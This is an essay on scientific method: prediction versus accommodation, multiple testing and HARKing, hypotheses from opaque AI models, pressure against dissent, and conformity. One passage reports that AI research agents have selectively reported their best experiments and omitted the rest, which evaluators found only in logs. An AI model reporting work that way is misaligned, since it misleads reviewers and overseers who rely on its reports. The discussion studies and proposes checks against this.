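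The history is less clear than Maher suggests. In 1882, four years before anyone found the third element, the Royal Society awarded its Davy Medal jointly to Mendeleev and Lothar Meyer, a German chemist who had drawn up a similar table without such detailed predictions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), historians and philosophers still dispute how much the predictions contributed to the table's acceptance.

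Maher's thought experiment isolates the question better. A woman watches 99 tosses of a normal-looking coin, which land in no apparent pattern. Asked for the results of the first 100 tosses, she recites the 99 she has seen and adds that the next will be heads. A man writes down all 100 results before the first toss. The first 99 tosses match his list, which has heads for the last. Both have asserted the same hypothesis, and the same 99 tosses fit it. Yet most people give the woman's prediction for the last toss a probability of about a half and the man's close to one.

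Bayes's theorem shows why. Suppose that only one person in a billion has a reliable way of foreseeing coin tosses, and everybody else guesses. A guesser has a 1 in 2^99 chance of getting 99 tosses right, or about 1 in 6 × 10^29. The man's 99 correct predictions therefore raise the odds that he has a reliable method from one in a billion to roughly 6 × 10^20 to 1 in favour. The woman's 99 correct answers do not change her odds, because anyone who had watched the tosses could have recited them.

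Maher concludes that how somebody found a hypothesis can bear on whether it is true, which Popper would have rejected. Successful prediction is evidence that a method of discovery is reliable, and that evidence is a reason to believe the hypotheses the method produces. Maher also shows that the effect disappears when people are already certain about the method. If everyone knew that the man had filled in his list by rolling dice, his 99 successes would be an astonishing coincidence, and his prediction for the last toss would still have a probability of one half.

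Few philosophers accept strong predictivism, the view that predicting data is better in itself than fitting a hypothesis to data already known. Dellsén finds this view mysterious, because no current theory of justification gives weight to how a hypothesis came into existence. The more common view, weak predictivism, is that prediction is a sign of something else that supports the hypothesis. Maher thinks it is a sign of a reliable method.

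Others think a successful prediction is a sign that the theorist already had good reasons for the hypothesis. In 1921 the economist John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". People who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some ground for it in earlier knowledge, and he thought that this ground, added to the data, explains why their hypotheses deserve more confidence. On his view, a lucky guess gains no support from having been made before the data were seen. The philosopher Marc Lange altered the coin example to make a similar point. If the 99 tosses alternate tails, heads, tails, heads, people trust the woman who watched them almost as much as the man who predicted them, because everyone can now see the pattern. In the original example, the man's success is the only sign that something connects the tosses.

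John Worrall therefore argues in *Prediction and accommodation revisited* that Maher has found no scientifically significant way in which the order of theory and evidence matters. Worrall asks instead whether the data were needed to fill in the theory's details. The wave theory of light does not specify the wavelength of the yellow light from a sodium lamp, but physicists can calculate it from the bright and dark bands the light makes after passing through two slits. Those bands support a particular version of the wave theory, but only for someone who already has reason to believe that light is a wave. If the theory with that wavelength filled in correctly predicts the bands from a single slit, that result supports the wave theory itself. Anyone can check whether a theory needed the data in this way without asking what its author knew or when.

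Prediction may also be a sign that a theorist has avoided overfitting, which means fitting a theory to the accidents in the data as well as to the pattern. Measurements contain errors, so a curve that passes through every point is probably following some of the errors. The Japanese statistician Hirotugu Akaike found a way to estimate how well a type of curve will predict new data:

score = log-likelihood of the best-fitting curve − number of adjustable parameters

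The better a curve fits the data, the higher its log-likelihood. A straight line has two adjustable parameters, slope and height. If the best line has a log-likelihood of −20, its score is −20 − 2 = −22. A wavy curve with eight parameters might fit better, with a log-likelihood of −17, but its score would be −17 − 8 = −25, so the line will probably predict new measurements more accurately.

Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober applied this result in 2004 to two imaginary scientists, Penny Predictor and Annie Accommodator. Penny builds her theory on part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie has all the data before she starts. Someone who can see both theories and calculate their scores does not also need to know how each theory was built. But someone who knows only that Penny predicted the data and Annie accommodated them has a reason to trust Penny's theory more, since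 Annie may have overfitted.

Roger White denies that full information would remove the advantage of prediction. Scientists depend on instruments, background assumptions and habits of judgement, and nobody knows exactly how reliable these are. Even an expert who knew every published fact could therefore learn from a successful prediction that their methods were working well. White is probably right about real scientists, but what they learn from the prediction is evidence about reliability, which a follower of Reichenbach can count as part of justification.

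*State of the field*, a survey of the debate, reports that predictivists largely agree that accommodated data still give a theory some support. Sometimes the support is overwhelming. The philosopher Deborah Mayo gives the example of a teacher who adds up a class's test scores and concludes that the average is a particular number. The teacher built this hypothesis from the scores, and it could hardly be better supported.

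The difference between prediction and accommodation matters to the dispute over social pressure, because people under pressure may endorse a theory whatever its merits and then explain how each new result fits it. Eric Barnes suggests that scientists value predictions partly because they protect against such colleagues. Dellsén points out that accommodation protects against another kind of misconduct. A scientist who already has a favourite hypothesis may be tempted to fake data that support it, but nobody can fake data to support a hypothesis that nobody has thought of yet. This is one reason to trust climate scientists who adjust their models to fit old temperature records, since even a determined sceptic can't reasonably accuse them of inventing the old records to suit the new models. Because prediction and accommodation protect against different kinds of misconduct, a scientific community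 gains from having some of each.

### How many hypotheses somebody tried

A researcher who tests enough hypotheses will find support for some of them by luck. If there is nothing to find, and n independent tests each use the 5 per cent significance level, the chance of at least one false positive is:

1 − 0.95^n

| Number of tests with nothing to find | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
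| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 100 | 99.4% |

In 1959 the statistician Leslie Kish discussed a study that had compared many aspects of infant training, such as nursing, weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail biting and adjustment to school. The study found a number of high correlations, but with so many pairs, some were likely to appear even if early training had no effect on any of the traits.

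To judge a reported correlation, a reader needs to know how many others the researcher examined. Suppose a test gives a positive result for 80 per cent of real links and 5 per cent of nonexistent ones. If a psychologist tests only whether early weaning leads to nail biting, a positive result is 16 times as probable if the link is real as if it is not. Another psychologist tests 20 links and announces that one of them is significant. The chance of finding at least one significant link to announce is 92 per cent if exactly one of the 20 is real and 64 per cent if none is, so the announcement is only about 1.4 times as probable in the first case. If the second psychologist leaves out the other 19 tests, the two published articles may look the same.

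Researchers can disguise such a search by writing the article as though they had expected the result. In 1998 the psychologist Norbert Kerr named this practice HARKing, for "hypothesizing after the results are known". For example, a psychologist might notice the link between weaning and nail biting in the data, then write an introduction explaining why earlier theories led her to suspect it, so that readers mistake an accommodation for a prediction. Dellsén notes that information about which one occurred may be mistaken or deliberately deceptive, and a prediction is a sign of a reliable method only if somebody made it in advance.

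Preregistration makes this disguise harder. Before seeing the data, researchers file a dated plan in a public registry, stating their hypothesis, what they will measure, how many people they will study and how they will analyse the results. Readers can then compare the plan with the article. Researchers may still look for unexpected patterns but should report them as suggestions for a new study. A false correlation that passed one test by luck has only a 5 per cent chance of passing another on fresh data. Researchers who plan 20 tests can also use a stricter level for each, such as 0.25 per cent, which brings the chance of any false positive back to about 5 per cent.

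A preregistered plan doesn't make a hypothesis more plausible, and it is useless if nobody compares it with the article or if the researchers wrote it after seeing the data. A registered report is a stricter arrangement in which a journal agrees to publish a study before anyone knows the results. Researchers have also used registered reports to study the effects of career pressure.

Statisticians disagree about why the search matters. Mayo holds that a hypothesis has strong support only if it has passed a severe test, one that it would probably have failed if it were false. The infant study would probably have produced some correlation whether or not training affected character, so its correlations had not passed such a test. On this view, the search affects how severe the test was, even if the researchers publish everything. A Bayesian can say that a reader with all 20 results does not need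 to know which one the psychologist singled out. The reader should then judge each link by its own data and its prior probability, which is usually low for a link that nobody had a reason to suspect. On both views, a reader who sees only the selected result will overestimate its support.

This refutes only a careless version of the separation view, on which readers need nothing beyond the hypothesis and the published data. Readers also need the history of the search, which is evidence because it describes how the data reached them. A biologist who reports that a lake contains no fish shorter than five centimetres should also report the size of the holes in the net, because shorter fish may have slipped through. The biologist's reasons for going fishing do not bear on the conclusion. Similarly, a psychologist who runs 20 tests to please a funder has the same 64 per cent chance of a false positive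 as one who runs them out of curiosity. The funder's pressure may explain why she ran so many tests or hid 19 of them, and knowing about it may lead a reader to ask how many she ran. The reader needs that number to judge how well the result supports her claim.

### Hypotheses from opaque models

Philosophers now argue over hypotheses that come from deep neural networks, which are computer models with up to billions of numbers that are adjusted automatically during training. Anyone with access to a network can read these numbers, but usually nobody can explain what rule the network follows. Scientists cannot trace the reasons for a network's suggestion, just as Kekulé's colleagues could not inspect his dream.

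The philosopher Eamon Duede argued in 2023 that this opacity does no harm if scientists confine the network to the context of discovery. In one of Duede's cases, mathematicians working with the company DeepMind in 2021 trained a network to predict an algebraic property of a knot from its geometry. The network was right about 78 per cent of the time, well above chance, which suggested that the two were connected. The mathematicians found that its accuracy depended mainly on three geometric quantities. They guessed a formula relating these to the algebraic property, found knots that violated it, corrected it and proved the new version. The proof does not depend on the network, so people can accept the proof without understanding the network.

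In Duede's other case, geophysicists trained a network in 2018 to forecast where aftershocks would occur. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the best existing theory scored 0.583 and the network scored 0.85. The researchers compared the network's forecasts with known physical quantities and found three measures of stress that accounted for nearly all the variation in the forecasts. Geophysicists could then test those quantities in the usual way. A year later Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo matched the network's score with a model that had two adjustable parameters instead of the network's 13,451. This supports Duede's view of the network as a guide, since the geophysicists did not need it once they knew what to look for.

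Duede accepts that opacity matters when the output is itself the finding, such as a medical diagnosis that a doctor will act on. But scientists increasingly use outputs in this way. AlphaFold, a family of models from Google DeepMind, has predicted the shapes of about 200 million proteins. Laboratories can check only a small fraction of these by experiment, so biologists often rely on a predicted shape that nobody has tested.

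Rathkopf (2026), in *From Hallucination to Reliability*, uses reliabilism to object to Duede's argument. Reliabilism is the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. For a reliabilist, a claim's justification comes from its origin, provided that "origin" means the process that produced the claim and how often that process errs. Rathkopf therefore thinks that scientists cannot leave all justification to later experiments. Before large-scale testing, AlphaFold's developers had reasons to expect it to be reliable, and those reasons helped it get funding.

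AlphaFold 3 (2024) sometimes generates a neat, compact shape for a part of a protein that has no fixed shape. Its developers have reduced these "hallucinations" but cannot eliminate them. The system therefore generates many candidate shapes and ranks them, penalising those in which atoms overlap and favouring those that leave more of the protein exposed, as shapeless regions usually are. It also gives each part of the selected shape a confidence score. The developers checked these scores on proteins outside the training data and found that low scores picked out the shapeless regions. Rathkopf concludes that the whole workflow can be reliable even though the network inside it is opaque and makes mistakes.

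Much of this fits the separation view. "AlphaFold drew this shape with high confidence, and such shapes are usually right" is an ordinary argument from evidence, like trusting the man who predicted 99 tosses. But a good record on one task may not carry over to another. Mo (2026), in *Position*, cites a study of 74 structures from a family of cell receptors, in which AlphaFold 3 captured the receptors' overall shape but often misplaced the molecules that bind to them. A biologist looking for a drug needs the model's record on placing those molecules, not on predicting overall shape. Duede has also argued that belief in the reliability of deep learning cannot be reduced to the kinds of belief people have in instruments or experts.

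The disagreement is over whether a biologist who knows nothing about AlphaFold's record can gain knowledge from the workflow. Rathkopf holds that the biologist can, because the workflow is in fact reliable. Reichenbach wanted reasons that other people could check, and this biologist has none to offer, although the developers do. Science can probably tolerate many such users, as long as somebody keeps testing the workflow and publishes its errors.

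AI systems now write the justifications too. Mo accepts that a discovery may come from anywhere, and agrees that the network's opacity did not matter in the knot case because a proof settled it. But Mo argues that without a proof, peer reviewers cannot adequately evaluate the justifications that AI systems produce. The stated reasons may not reflect how the system reached its result, the systems produce more than people can review, and current records do not show how such systems typically fail. Reviewers also have to trust human authors in some respects, but authors have reputations to lose and can answer questions. Mo thinks an AI system cannot be meaningfully held accountable.

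The worry about stated reasons is weaker when the argument is complete on the page. A computer can check a formal proof that is too long for any referee. The worry is much stronger for experiments, where part of the argument is a report of what the system did. Mo describes an agent, an AI system that carries out research tasks on its own, trying 10,000 configurations overnight. If none of them made any difference, tests at the 5 per cent level would still find about 500 that seemed to. An agent that reports the best one and omits the rest repeats the second psychologist's error on a much larger scale. Mo cites a 2025 evaluation of two AI research systems that found this kind of selection, among other faults. Mo reports that readers of the finished papers could easily miss the problems. The evaluators needed the systems' logs and code to detect them.

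Mo therefore proposes that research tools record every experiment automatically and that people concentrate on the claims where mistakes would matter most. The log would let readers count an agent's tests, as preregistration lets them count a psychologist's. But a log of 10,000 experiments is too long for a reviewer to read, so reviewers will need software to search it for omissions. Someone will have to test that software on logs with known faults, as AlphaFold's developers tested its confidence scores on proteins whose structures they already knew.

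## Does pressure against dissent weaken the case for a belief?

Software can search an AI agent's log for experiments it left out, but there is no similar log of the objections that scientists are too afraid to raise. Suppose a reader learns that scientists who dispute a claim lose friends and promotions. The reader may then have a reason to become less confident in the claim, because some arguments against it may never have been published. That may be true even if every published argument for the claim is sound, and even though the pressure itself is not evidence against it.

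### Mill on the liberty to contradict

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill distinguished between presuming an opinion true because critics have had every chance to refute it and have failed, and assuming it true in order to deny them that chance. He wrote that "complete liberty of contradicting and disproving our opinion" is what justifies acting on it.

Mill's boldest example was Newton's physics, which in 1859 had better support than almost any other theory. He wrote that if nobody were allowed to question it, people could not "feel as complete assurance of its truth as they now do". They would have the same observations of the planets, but could no longer assume that anyone who found a mistake would have announced it.

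Mill worried more about social stigma than about legal penalties, which he thought did most of their harm by strengthening that stigma. He also argued that the threat of losing a livelihood silences people as effectively as the threat of prison. In his view, stigma makes people disguise unpopular opinions without destroying the opinions themselves, and it keeps timid thinkers away from any line of thought that might end in a forbidden conclusion.

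Mill expected the number of undisputed doctrines to grow as knowledge improved, and he welcomed this where the doctrines were true. He also made an exception for mathematics, where he thought all the argument is on one side. But in natural science another explanation is always possible, such as phlogiston instead of oxygen, and somebody has to show why it is wrong.

A physicist in 1859 might have answered that the planets move the same way whether or not people are allowed to criticise Newton. If the available observations supported his theory, it is not obvious why the freedom to criticise it should matter.

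### Three engineers and a dam

In *The Epistemic Significance of Social Pressure* (2022), the philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi defended Mill by treating pressure as a defeater, a consideration that removes or reduces the justification a belief would otherwise have. For example, someone who sees a red-looking wall and then learns that a red lamp is shining on it has a defeater for the belief that the wall is red. A white wall would also look red under the lamp, although the lamp is no evidence that the wall is some other colour.

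Joshi argues that when people have an incentive not to share evidence against a claim, anyone who knows about the incentive has a defeater for believing the claim. The defeater is usually partial, meaning that the person should be less confident in the claim but need not give up the belief. It is also prima facie, meaning that further information can cancel it.

In his main example, three engineers look after a dam that supplies a community with power and water. Local politicians have staked their reputations on it, so nobody welcomes doubts. All three engineers know that the builders used proper materials and the structural design is good. Each also keeps one piece of bad news private. One knows that rainfall has been unusually high, another that the spillway has defects, and the third that the outlet pipe has been poorly maintained.

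Joshi gives the five facts equal weight. Each engineer therefore has two reasons to think the dam will hold and one to think it will break, and, without anyone lying or reasoning badly, concludes that it will hold. Together, though, the engineers have three reasons to think it will break and two to think it will hold. Suppose the odds start even, each reassuring fact doubles the odds that the dam will hold, and each worrying fact halves them. An engineer working alone arrives at odds of 2 to 1, or a 67 per cent chance that the dam will hold. Anyone who knew all five facts would arrive at 1 to 2, or 33 per cent.

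An engineer who notices the pressure cannot tell what her colleagues are holding back. But she has kept quiet about the spillway herself, so she cannot treat their silence as a sign that they have found nothing. Joshi concludes that she should be less confident than her own three facts would warrant, and perhaps suspend judgement. She need not be as pessimistic as she would be if she had heard about the rain and the pipe, because hers might be the only bad news.

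Pressure can also stop people from looking for evidence, as in the dye factory. If astronomers of Mill's day could have lost their posts for checking Newton's theory, they might have taken much longer to notice that Mercury departed from its predicted orbit.

### What silence is worth

A short calculation shows how much difference the pressure can make. Suppose a claim starts with a probability of 0.5. If it is false, there is a 0.8 chance that somebody has found evidence against it. If it is true, the chance is 0.2, since evidence can mislead. Nobody has reported any such evidence. Let r be the chance that people report it if they have it. Then:

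P(silence | claim true) = 1 − 0.2r

P(silence | claim false) = 1 − 0.8r

From even odds, Bayes's theorem gives the probability of the claim after silence as the first figure divided by the sum of the two.

| Chance that people report contrary evidence | Silence if the claim is true | Silence if it is false | Probability of the claim after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
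| 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

A reader who believes that everyone is free to speak will treat the silence as evidence for the claim and raise its probability to 0.80. If the reader then learns that people report only a quarter of contrary evidence, the reader should lower that probability to about 0.54. It falls because the silence was weaker evidence than it seemed, even though the reader has learned nothing new about the subject of the claim.

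The pressure has removed support that the lack of objections would otherwise have given the claim. It has not counted against the claim, since the probability never falls below 0.5, and it has not counted in favour either. This matters to the dispute between followers of Reichenbach and their critics, because pressure in this case is no reason to believe or disbelieve anything, yet knowing about it changes how far the claim is justified. A follower of Reichenbach can accept this by counting facts about who was free to speak as part of the evidence, just as the size of the holes in a fishing net affects what we can infer from the catch. But nobody can maintain that pressure on a claim's critics interests only historians. Longino made openness to criticism a condition of justification, and Joshi's argument gives people a reason to care about it even if they think that justification depends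 on evidence alone.

### Suppressing misleading evidence

One objection is that some evidence should be suppressed. People reason badly and fall for conspiracy theories, so pressure that keeps a misleading study out of circulation may lead more of them to believe the truth.

Joshi replies with an example. Benazir has what she takes to be evidence for a claim. Carol is certain that the claim is false and can damage Benazir's career. Arturo has no opinion. If Carol uses her power to stop Arturo from hearing the evidence, she is judging it on his behalf. But if people reason badly, Carol probably does too, and people tend to be harder on arguments whose conclusions they dislike, as Mahoney's reviewers were. Arturo has no stake in the conclusion. Even if Carol were perfectly rational, she would not know what else Arturo knows, and Benazir's evidence might justify a conclusion when combined with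 his evidence but not with hers.

Joshi also doubts that pressure tends to favour the truth. He cites the "spiral of silence" that the German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann described in 1974. People who fear isolation stop expressing views that seem to be losing ground, which makes those views seem weaker still and leads others to fall silent too. The winning side may simply be louder, better organised or more popular with journalists. Joshi compares trusting this process to setting sail for Bermuda, letting the wind steer, and assuming that the first land one reaches is Bermuda.

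Part of his case rests on Mill's list of truths that persecutors put down. This is weak support, because people remember Galileo but few historians record the nonsense that ridicule stopped. In the same passage, Mill makes the more useful observation that penalties generally stop the spread of truth and error alike. If so, a belief gains no support from having survived while penalties protected it from dissent.

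The calculation answers the objection more directly because it already assumes that a true claim has a one in five chance of attracting misleading evidence. Suppressing that evidence may save people from a mistake, but then hearing no objections can no longer reassure them. Pressure can therefore increase the number of people who hold a true belief while weakening their reason to hold it.

### Leaving objections to the experts

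The philosopher Endre Begby pointed out in 2021 that experts can legitimately forewarn the public about misleading evidence. Suppose a small study reports a link between a vaccine and autism. A doctor tells parents that they may hear about the study, but that careful reviews of many studies have found no link. Parents who cannot assess the statistics now have a reason to discount the study, because someone who can has already taken the study into account.

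Joshi accepts this, and concedes that if a man ignores the warning and keeps promoting the study to people whom no doctor has reached, pressure on him to stop probably does good. But the warning is only as reliable as the experts' evidence. The three engineers could sincerely tell the town to ignore any rumours about the dam, even though each had seen a lopsided share of the facts. Mill had similarly argued that specialists left to deal with difficult objections cannot answer those that nobody dares to state.

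Joshi went further in a 2025 follow-up article, arguing that lay people are entitled to trust experts only if experts respond publicly to objections, including poor ones. He argued that experts are in the same position as lay people outside their own narrow specialities. *Social Epistemic Warrant?* (Levy 2026) replies that this standard would make trust impossible, because people who cannot tell a good objection from a bad one also cannot tell whether an expert has answered it well or is bluffing.

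Levy thinks people can do without answers to objections. They may reason that if an objection were any good, experts would have dealt with it by now. This reasoning is sound when three conditions hold: experts address the objections worth addressing, they change their minds when an objection is strong enough, and the public hears when they do. The last condition fails for small details. If a video claims that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 2.45 to 3.98 degrees rather than 2.5 to 4, viewers cannot use this reasoning to dismiss it, because no newspaper would report so slight a change. But they would surely hear if climate scientists stopped believing that people were warming the planet.

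Levy admits that someone who trusts an unreliable field may feel just as secure as someone who trusts a reliable one. He also allows that a person's trust could survive some censorship of social media, as long as the experts have considered the banned objections.

This is a good reply to the demand that experts answer everything in public, but it does not remove the difficulty about the dam. All three of Levy's conditions can hold when the public is under pressure, but pressure on experts undermines the first two, because a toxicologist who would lose her job for raising an objection may never raise it. For both philosophers, then, the freedom that matters most to lay people's trust is experts' freedom to disagree with one another.

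### Which consensus should people doubt?

Joshi had already made the argument in *Why It's OK to Speak Your Mind* (2021), advising readers to treat the conclusions of communities under pressure "with a generous serving of salt". Hannon argued in *Is There a Duty to Speak Your Mind?* that this advice has an awkward consequence. Pressure tends to be strongest on subjects such as gun control, carbon taxes and immigration, so people would have to be most sceptical of research on the questions where governments most need answers.

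Joshi accepts much of this. He imagines a dictatorship called Utopia, where economists who report bad news disappear. The remaining economists publish cheerful graphs, and an outsider can find no errors in them. A citizen should still distrust these economists, but can trust Utopia's weather forecasters, and its physicists when they compare two electrical conductors, because the regime does not care what the forecasters and physicists find. As a rough guide, Joshi suggests looking for harmful pressure where researchers have an emotional stake in the answer.

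But a geologist who declared the earth flat would also lose the respect of colleagues. If any stigma were enough to justify serious doubt, flat-earthers could cite their unpopularity as a reason to take them seriously. Joshi answers, much as defenders of criticism do, that a penalty is damaging when people apply it regardless of how good the evidence is. He admits that outside the extreme cases it is often hard to tell whether people are doing this.

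The calculation also suggests that pressure against dissent makes a negligible difference to someone who already has good grounds for being nearly certain of a claim. Silence multiplied the odds on the claim by 4 with full reporting and by about 1.2 with a quarter reported. Someone starting at a probability of 0.99 would therefore reach 0.997 with free discussion and 0.992 with pressure.

This protects a consensus only if the original 0.99 rests on evidence that was not filtered by the same pressure. The case for a round earth has such evidence, since navigators, airlines and rival space agencies all depend on it and would have noticed a mistake. In Utopia, every graph showing prosperity came from an economist who would have disappeared for drawing a different one, so the case for its prosperity has no such support. To judge a consensus, people need to know how much of the case for it would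 remain if they ignored the absence of objections.

The argument also gives a doubter no reason to adopt any particular alternative. Suppose a person discovers that climate scientists face social penalties for questioning human responsibility for warming. That might justify slightly less confidence in the consensus, but it does not make the sun a better explanation, since climate models already include changes in solar activity.

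Several things could cancel the defeater altogether. Joshi compares gathering evidence to drawing marbles from the top of a shaken jar. If eight out of ten are blue, most of the marbles in the jar are probably blue. But if the red marbles are heavier, they will have sunk, and the sample will be misleading. If they also contain iron and a magnet is pulling them upwards, the sample may still be fair. A person can rely on it only if they know that the two forces roughly balance.

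Hannon proposes a social version of the magnet. If one community punishes arguments that abortion is permissible and another punishes arguments that it isn't, each will overlook a good deal, but together they may consider the arguments on both sides. This works only if somebody reads the work of both communities, and it doesn't help with evidence that both dislike.

Joshi's later essay *What is the Point of Free Speech?* proposes variety among institutions as the remedy. A scholar whose university punishes a conclusion can move to one that does not, which weakens the threat. If every university has the same outlook, the scholar has nowhere to go. Tenure then helps less than it seems to, because it protects only people a university has already hired.

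### Asking scientists whether they keep quiet

The most detailed recent survey of how much scientists hold back is *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*, by Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues (2024). They first interviewed 41 scholars to find out which conclusions were taboo, and chose ten. In late 2021 they invited 4,603 psychology professors at 133 American universities to give their views anonymously. Only 470, or about 10 per cent, answered any of the questions.

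The professors rated, on a scale from 0 to 100, how confident they were that each conclusion was true or false, and how reluctant they would be to share their beliefs about it openly in a professional setting such as a conference. Average reluctance ranged from 26, for the claim that demographic diversity often worsens performance at work, to 50, for the claim that sexual coercion evolved because it gave some men an advantage. Professors differed widely, with some feeling no reluctance and others extreme reluctance.

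Joshi's argument depends more on the direction of the pressure than on its average strength. For nine of the ten conclusions, professors who believed the conclusion were more reluctant to speak, with correlations between 0.15 and 0.50. The exception was the claim that academia discriminates against Black people, where the doubters were more reluctant. Someone who judged professional opinion by listening at conferences would therefore underestimate how many psychologists held the unpopular view.

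Tenured and untenured professors were about equally reluctant to share their views, averaging 40.0 and 40.6 across the ten topics. When asked what they would risk by sharing them, professors rated dismissal at only 18, but attacks on social media at 64 and ostracism by peers at 55, and tenure does little to protect anyone from those two.

The professors' answers also suggest that they may overestimate their colleagues' hostility. Their average ratings of how strongly scholars should be discouraged from testing each conclusion ranged from 6 to 23, and they tended to feel contempt for peers who petition to retract papers on moral grounds. But a few determined opponents can make a professor's life unpleasant, and the survey cannot show whether their fears are exaggerated.

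The low response rate is a serious weakness. Clark and colleagues found that their sample closely resembled the profession in age, sex, rank and politics, but they could not check whether its attitudes to taboos were typical. Professors angry about censorship may have been more likely to reply, and the most frightened less likely. The results also concern ten topics chosen for being contentious, in one discipline and one country, so they are not evidence about chemists, or about psychologists who study eyesight.

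*Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* reports that in other surveys, of American, British and Canadian academics, between 9 and 25 per cent supported campaigns to dismiss scholars who report controversial findings, as did 43 per cent of PhD students. In a national survey of American faculty, between 4 and 11 per cent had been disciplined or threatened with discipline over their teaching or research. Supporting a campaign in a survey is easier than joining one, so the figures for support probably overstate how many scholars would act against a colleague.

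Some of the pressure comes from the public. Everyone interviewed for *Public backlash against science communicators* described or suspected self-censorship by scientists. It was seldom total or permanent, and some scientists who withdrew from public life later returned. A scientist who declines television interviews but keeps publishing has withheld nothing from other researchers. Scientists who abandoned contested research topics did more damage to the evidence, because that work may never have been done.

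None of these studies measures the share of contrary evidence that people report, which the calculation requires. The professors rated how reluctant they were to state their beliefs, but a reluctant professor may speak up anyway, or may have no evidence that colleagues lack. Reluctance can also come from modesty, since few psychologists are experts on both crime and gender identity, though modesty alone would not explain why those who believed the taboo conclusions were usually more reluctant. The surveys give grounds to suspect that silence on these ten topics is weaker evidence than it looks, but they do not show whether any unreported evidence exists or how strong it is.

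## Do conformity and rivalry help scientists reach the truth?

In the 1950s, the American psychologist Solomon Asch used students to test what people actually do when everyone around them disagrees, which surveys of reluctant professors do not show. Each student sat in a group and said aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The other members were working for Asch, and in 12 of the 18 rounds the student heard them all give the same wrong answer before replying. People who judged the lines alone almost never made a mistake, but Asch's 123 students gave the wrong answer about 37 per cent of the time in those 12 rounds.

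### How often people go along with a group

Bond and Smith (1996), in *Culture and Conformity*, pooled 133 experiments of this kind, with 4,627 participants in 17 countries. The average error rate was 29 per cent overall and 25 per cent in the experiments that copied Asch's procedure most closely. Conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s. It was higher in countries where people tend to put the group before the individual.

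*The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) repeated the experiment with 210 people in Bern and found an error rate of 33 per cent. When participants earned one Swiss franc for each correct answer, the rate fell to 25 per cent. Participants also gave yes-or-no opinions on political questions. When the rest of the group said trade unions should have more power, 72 per cent of participants said so too, compared with 29 per cent when the group said no. The average difference over five such questions was 38 percentage points.

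*Manufacturing Pessimism* objects that psychologists usually present Asch's work as proof that people conform, although roughly two thirds of the answers were independent and some participants never gave in. It is also unclear how much of the conformity came from fear of disapproval. Bond and Smith expected people to conform less when the majority would not learn their answers, but found no significant difference. Some participants may have conformed because they thought so many other people were unlikely to be wrong.

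None of these rates is an estimate for scientists. Most participants were students, usually among strangers, who risked only a little awkwardness. Scientists have training and can repeat a doubtful measurement, which should make it easier for them to resist a group. But they also need the good opinion of the same colleagues for decades, and scientific questions are harder than comparing lines. In a 1996 experiment that Franzen and Mader describe, paying participants for accuracy roughly halved conformity on an easy task but increased it on a difficult one, perhaps because people who were unsure looked to others for help.

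Asch also studied single answers, whereas a scientific community learns over years as its members exchange results. Philosophers have used mathematical models to study how conformity might affect that process.

### A model of doctors who share their results

The economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal published the basic model in 1998, and the philosopher Kevin Zollman applied it to scientists in 2007. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, explain it with doctors who are choosing between an old drug and a new one:

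1. The doctors know that the old drug cures half of their patients. The new drug is better, but they know only that its cure rate is either a certain amount higher or the same amount lower.
2. Each doctor starts with a random degree of belief that the new drug is better, and prescribes it if that belief is above 0.5.
3. Each doctor treats a batch of patients, then looks at the results and at those of the doctors he or she is in touch with, who are called neighbours.
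4. Each doctor revises the belief by Bayes's theorem, chooses a drug again and treats another batch.

Suppose the new drug cures 60 per cent of patients, and the doctors know that the figure is either 60 or 40. Each cure multiplies the odds in the drug's favour by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. One doctor starts with a belief of 0.6 that the drug is better, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. She tries the drug on ten patients and cures six. Cures outnumber failures by two, so her odds rise to 1.5 × 1.5², or about 3.4 to 1, and her belief rises to 0.77.

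Her only neighbour, however, has cured three patients out of ten. A result that bad happens only about 5 per cent of the time with this drug, but neither doctor can know that it was bad luck. Failures outnumber cures by four, so she divides her odds by 1.5⁴. The odds fall to 2 to 3, a belief of 0.4, so she goes back to the old drug.

If every doctor does the same, nobody collects more evidence about the new drug, and the mistake becomes permanent. Yet they have all reasoned perfectly from genuine data, and none of them has been under pressure.

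### A reward for doing what colleagues do

Weatherall and O'Connor, in *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, added a wish to fit in. In their version, the doctors are uncertain about the success rates of both options, A and B, and choose the one with the higher expected payoff:

payoff from A = k × (a − b) + expected success rate of A

payoff from B = k × (b − a) + expected success rate of B

Here a and b are the numbers of neighbours who chose A and B in the last round, and k measures how much the doctor cares about matching each of them. The wish to fit in affects only what doctors choose. They still revise their beliefs correctly, so they can believe one option is better while choosing the other.

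Their main example is Ignaz Semmelweis, a Hungarian doctor who took a post at a Vienna maternity clinic in 1846. About 10 per cent of mothers there died of childbed fever, compared with 3 to 4 per cent in the clinic next door. Student doctors, who also dissected corpses, worked in his clinic, and student midwives worked in the other. In March 1847 a colleague died of a similar illness after cutting himself during an autopsy. Semmelweis concluded that the student doctors were carrying "cadaverous particles" to the mothers, and he made the students wash their hands. Deaths fell sharply, but other doctors took offence and rejected the practice.

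Imagine a doctor who believes, from Semmelweis's figures, that 97 per cent of mothers survive if he washes his hands and 90 per cent if he does not. He has five close colleagues, and k is 0.02.

| Colleagues who wash | Payoff from not washing | Payoff from washing | What the doctor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 + 0.10 = 1.00 | 0.97 − 0.10 = 0.87 | Does not wash |
| 1 | 0.90 + 0.06 = 0.96 | 0.97 − 0.06 = 0.91 | Does not wash |
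| 2 | 0.90 + 0.02 = 0.92 | 0.97 − 0.02 = 0.95 | Washes |

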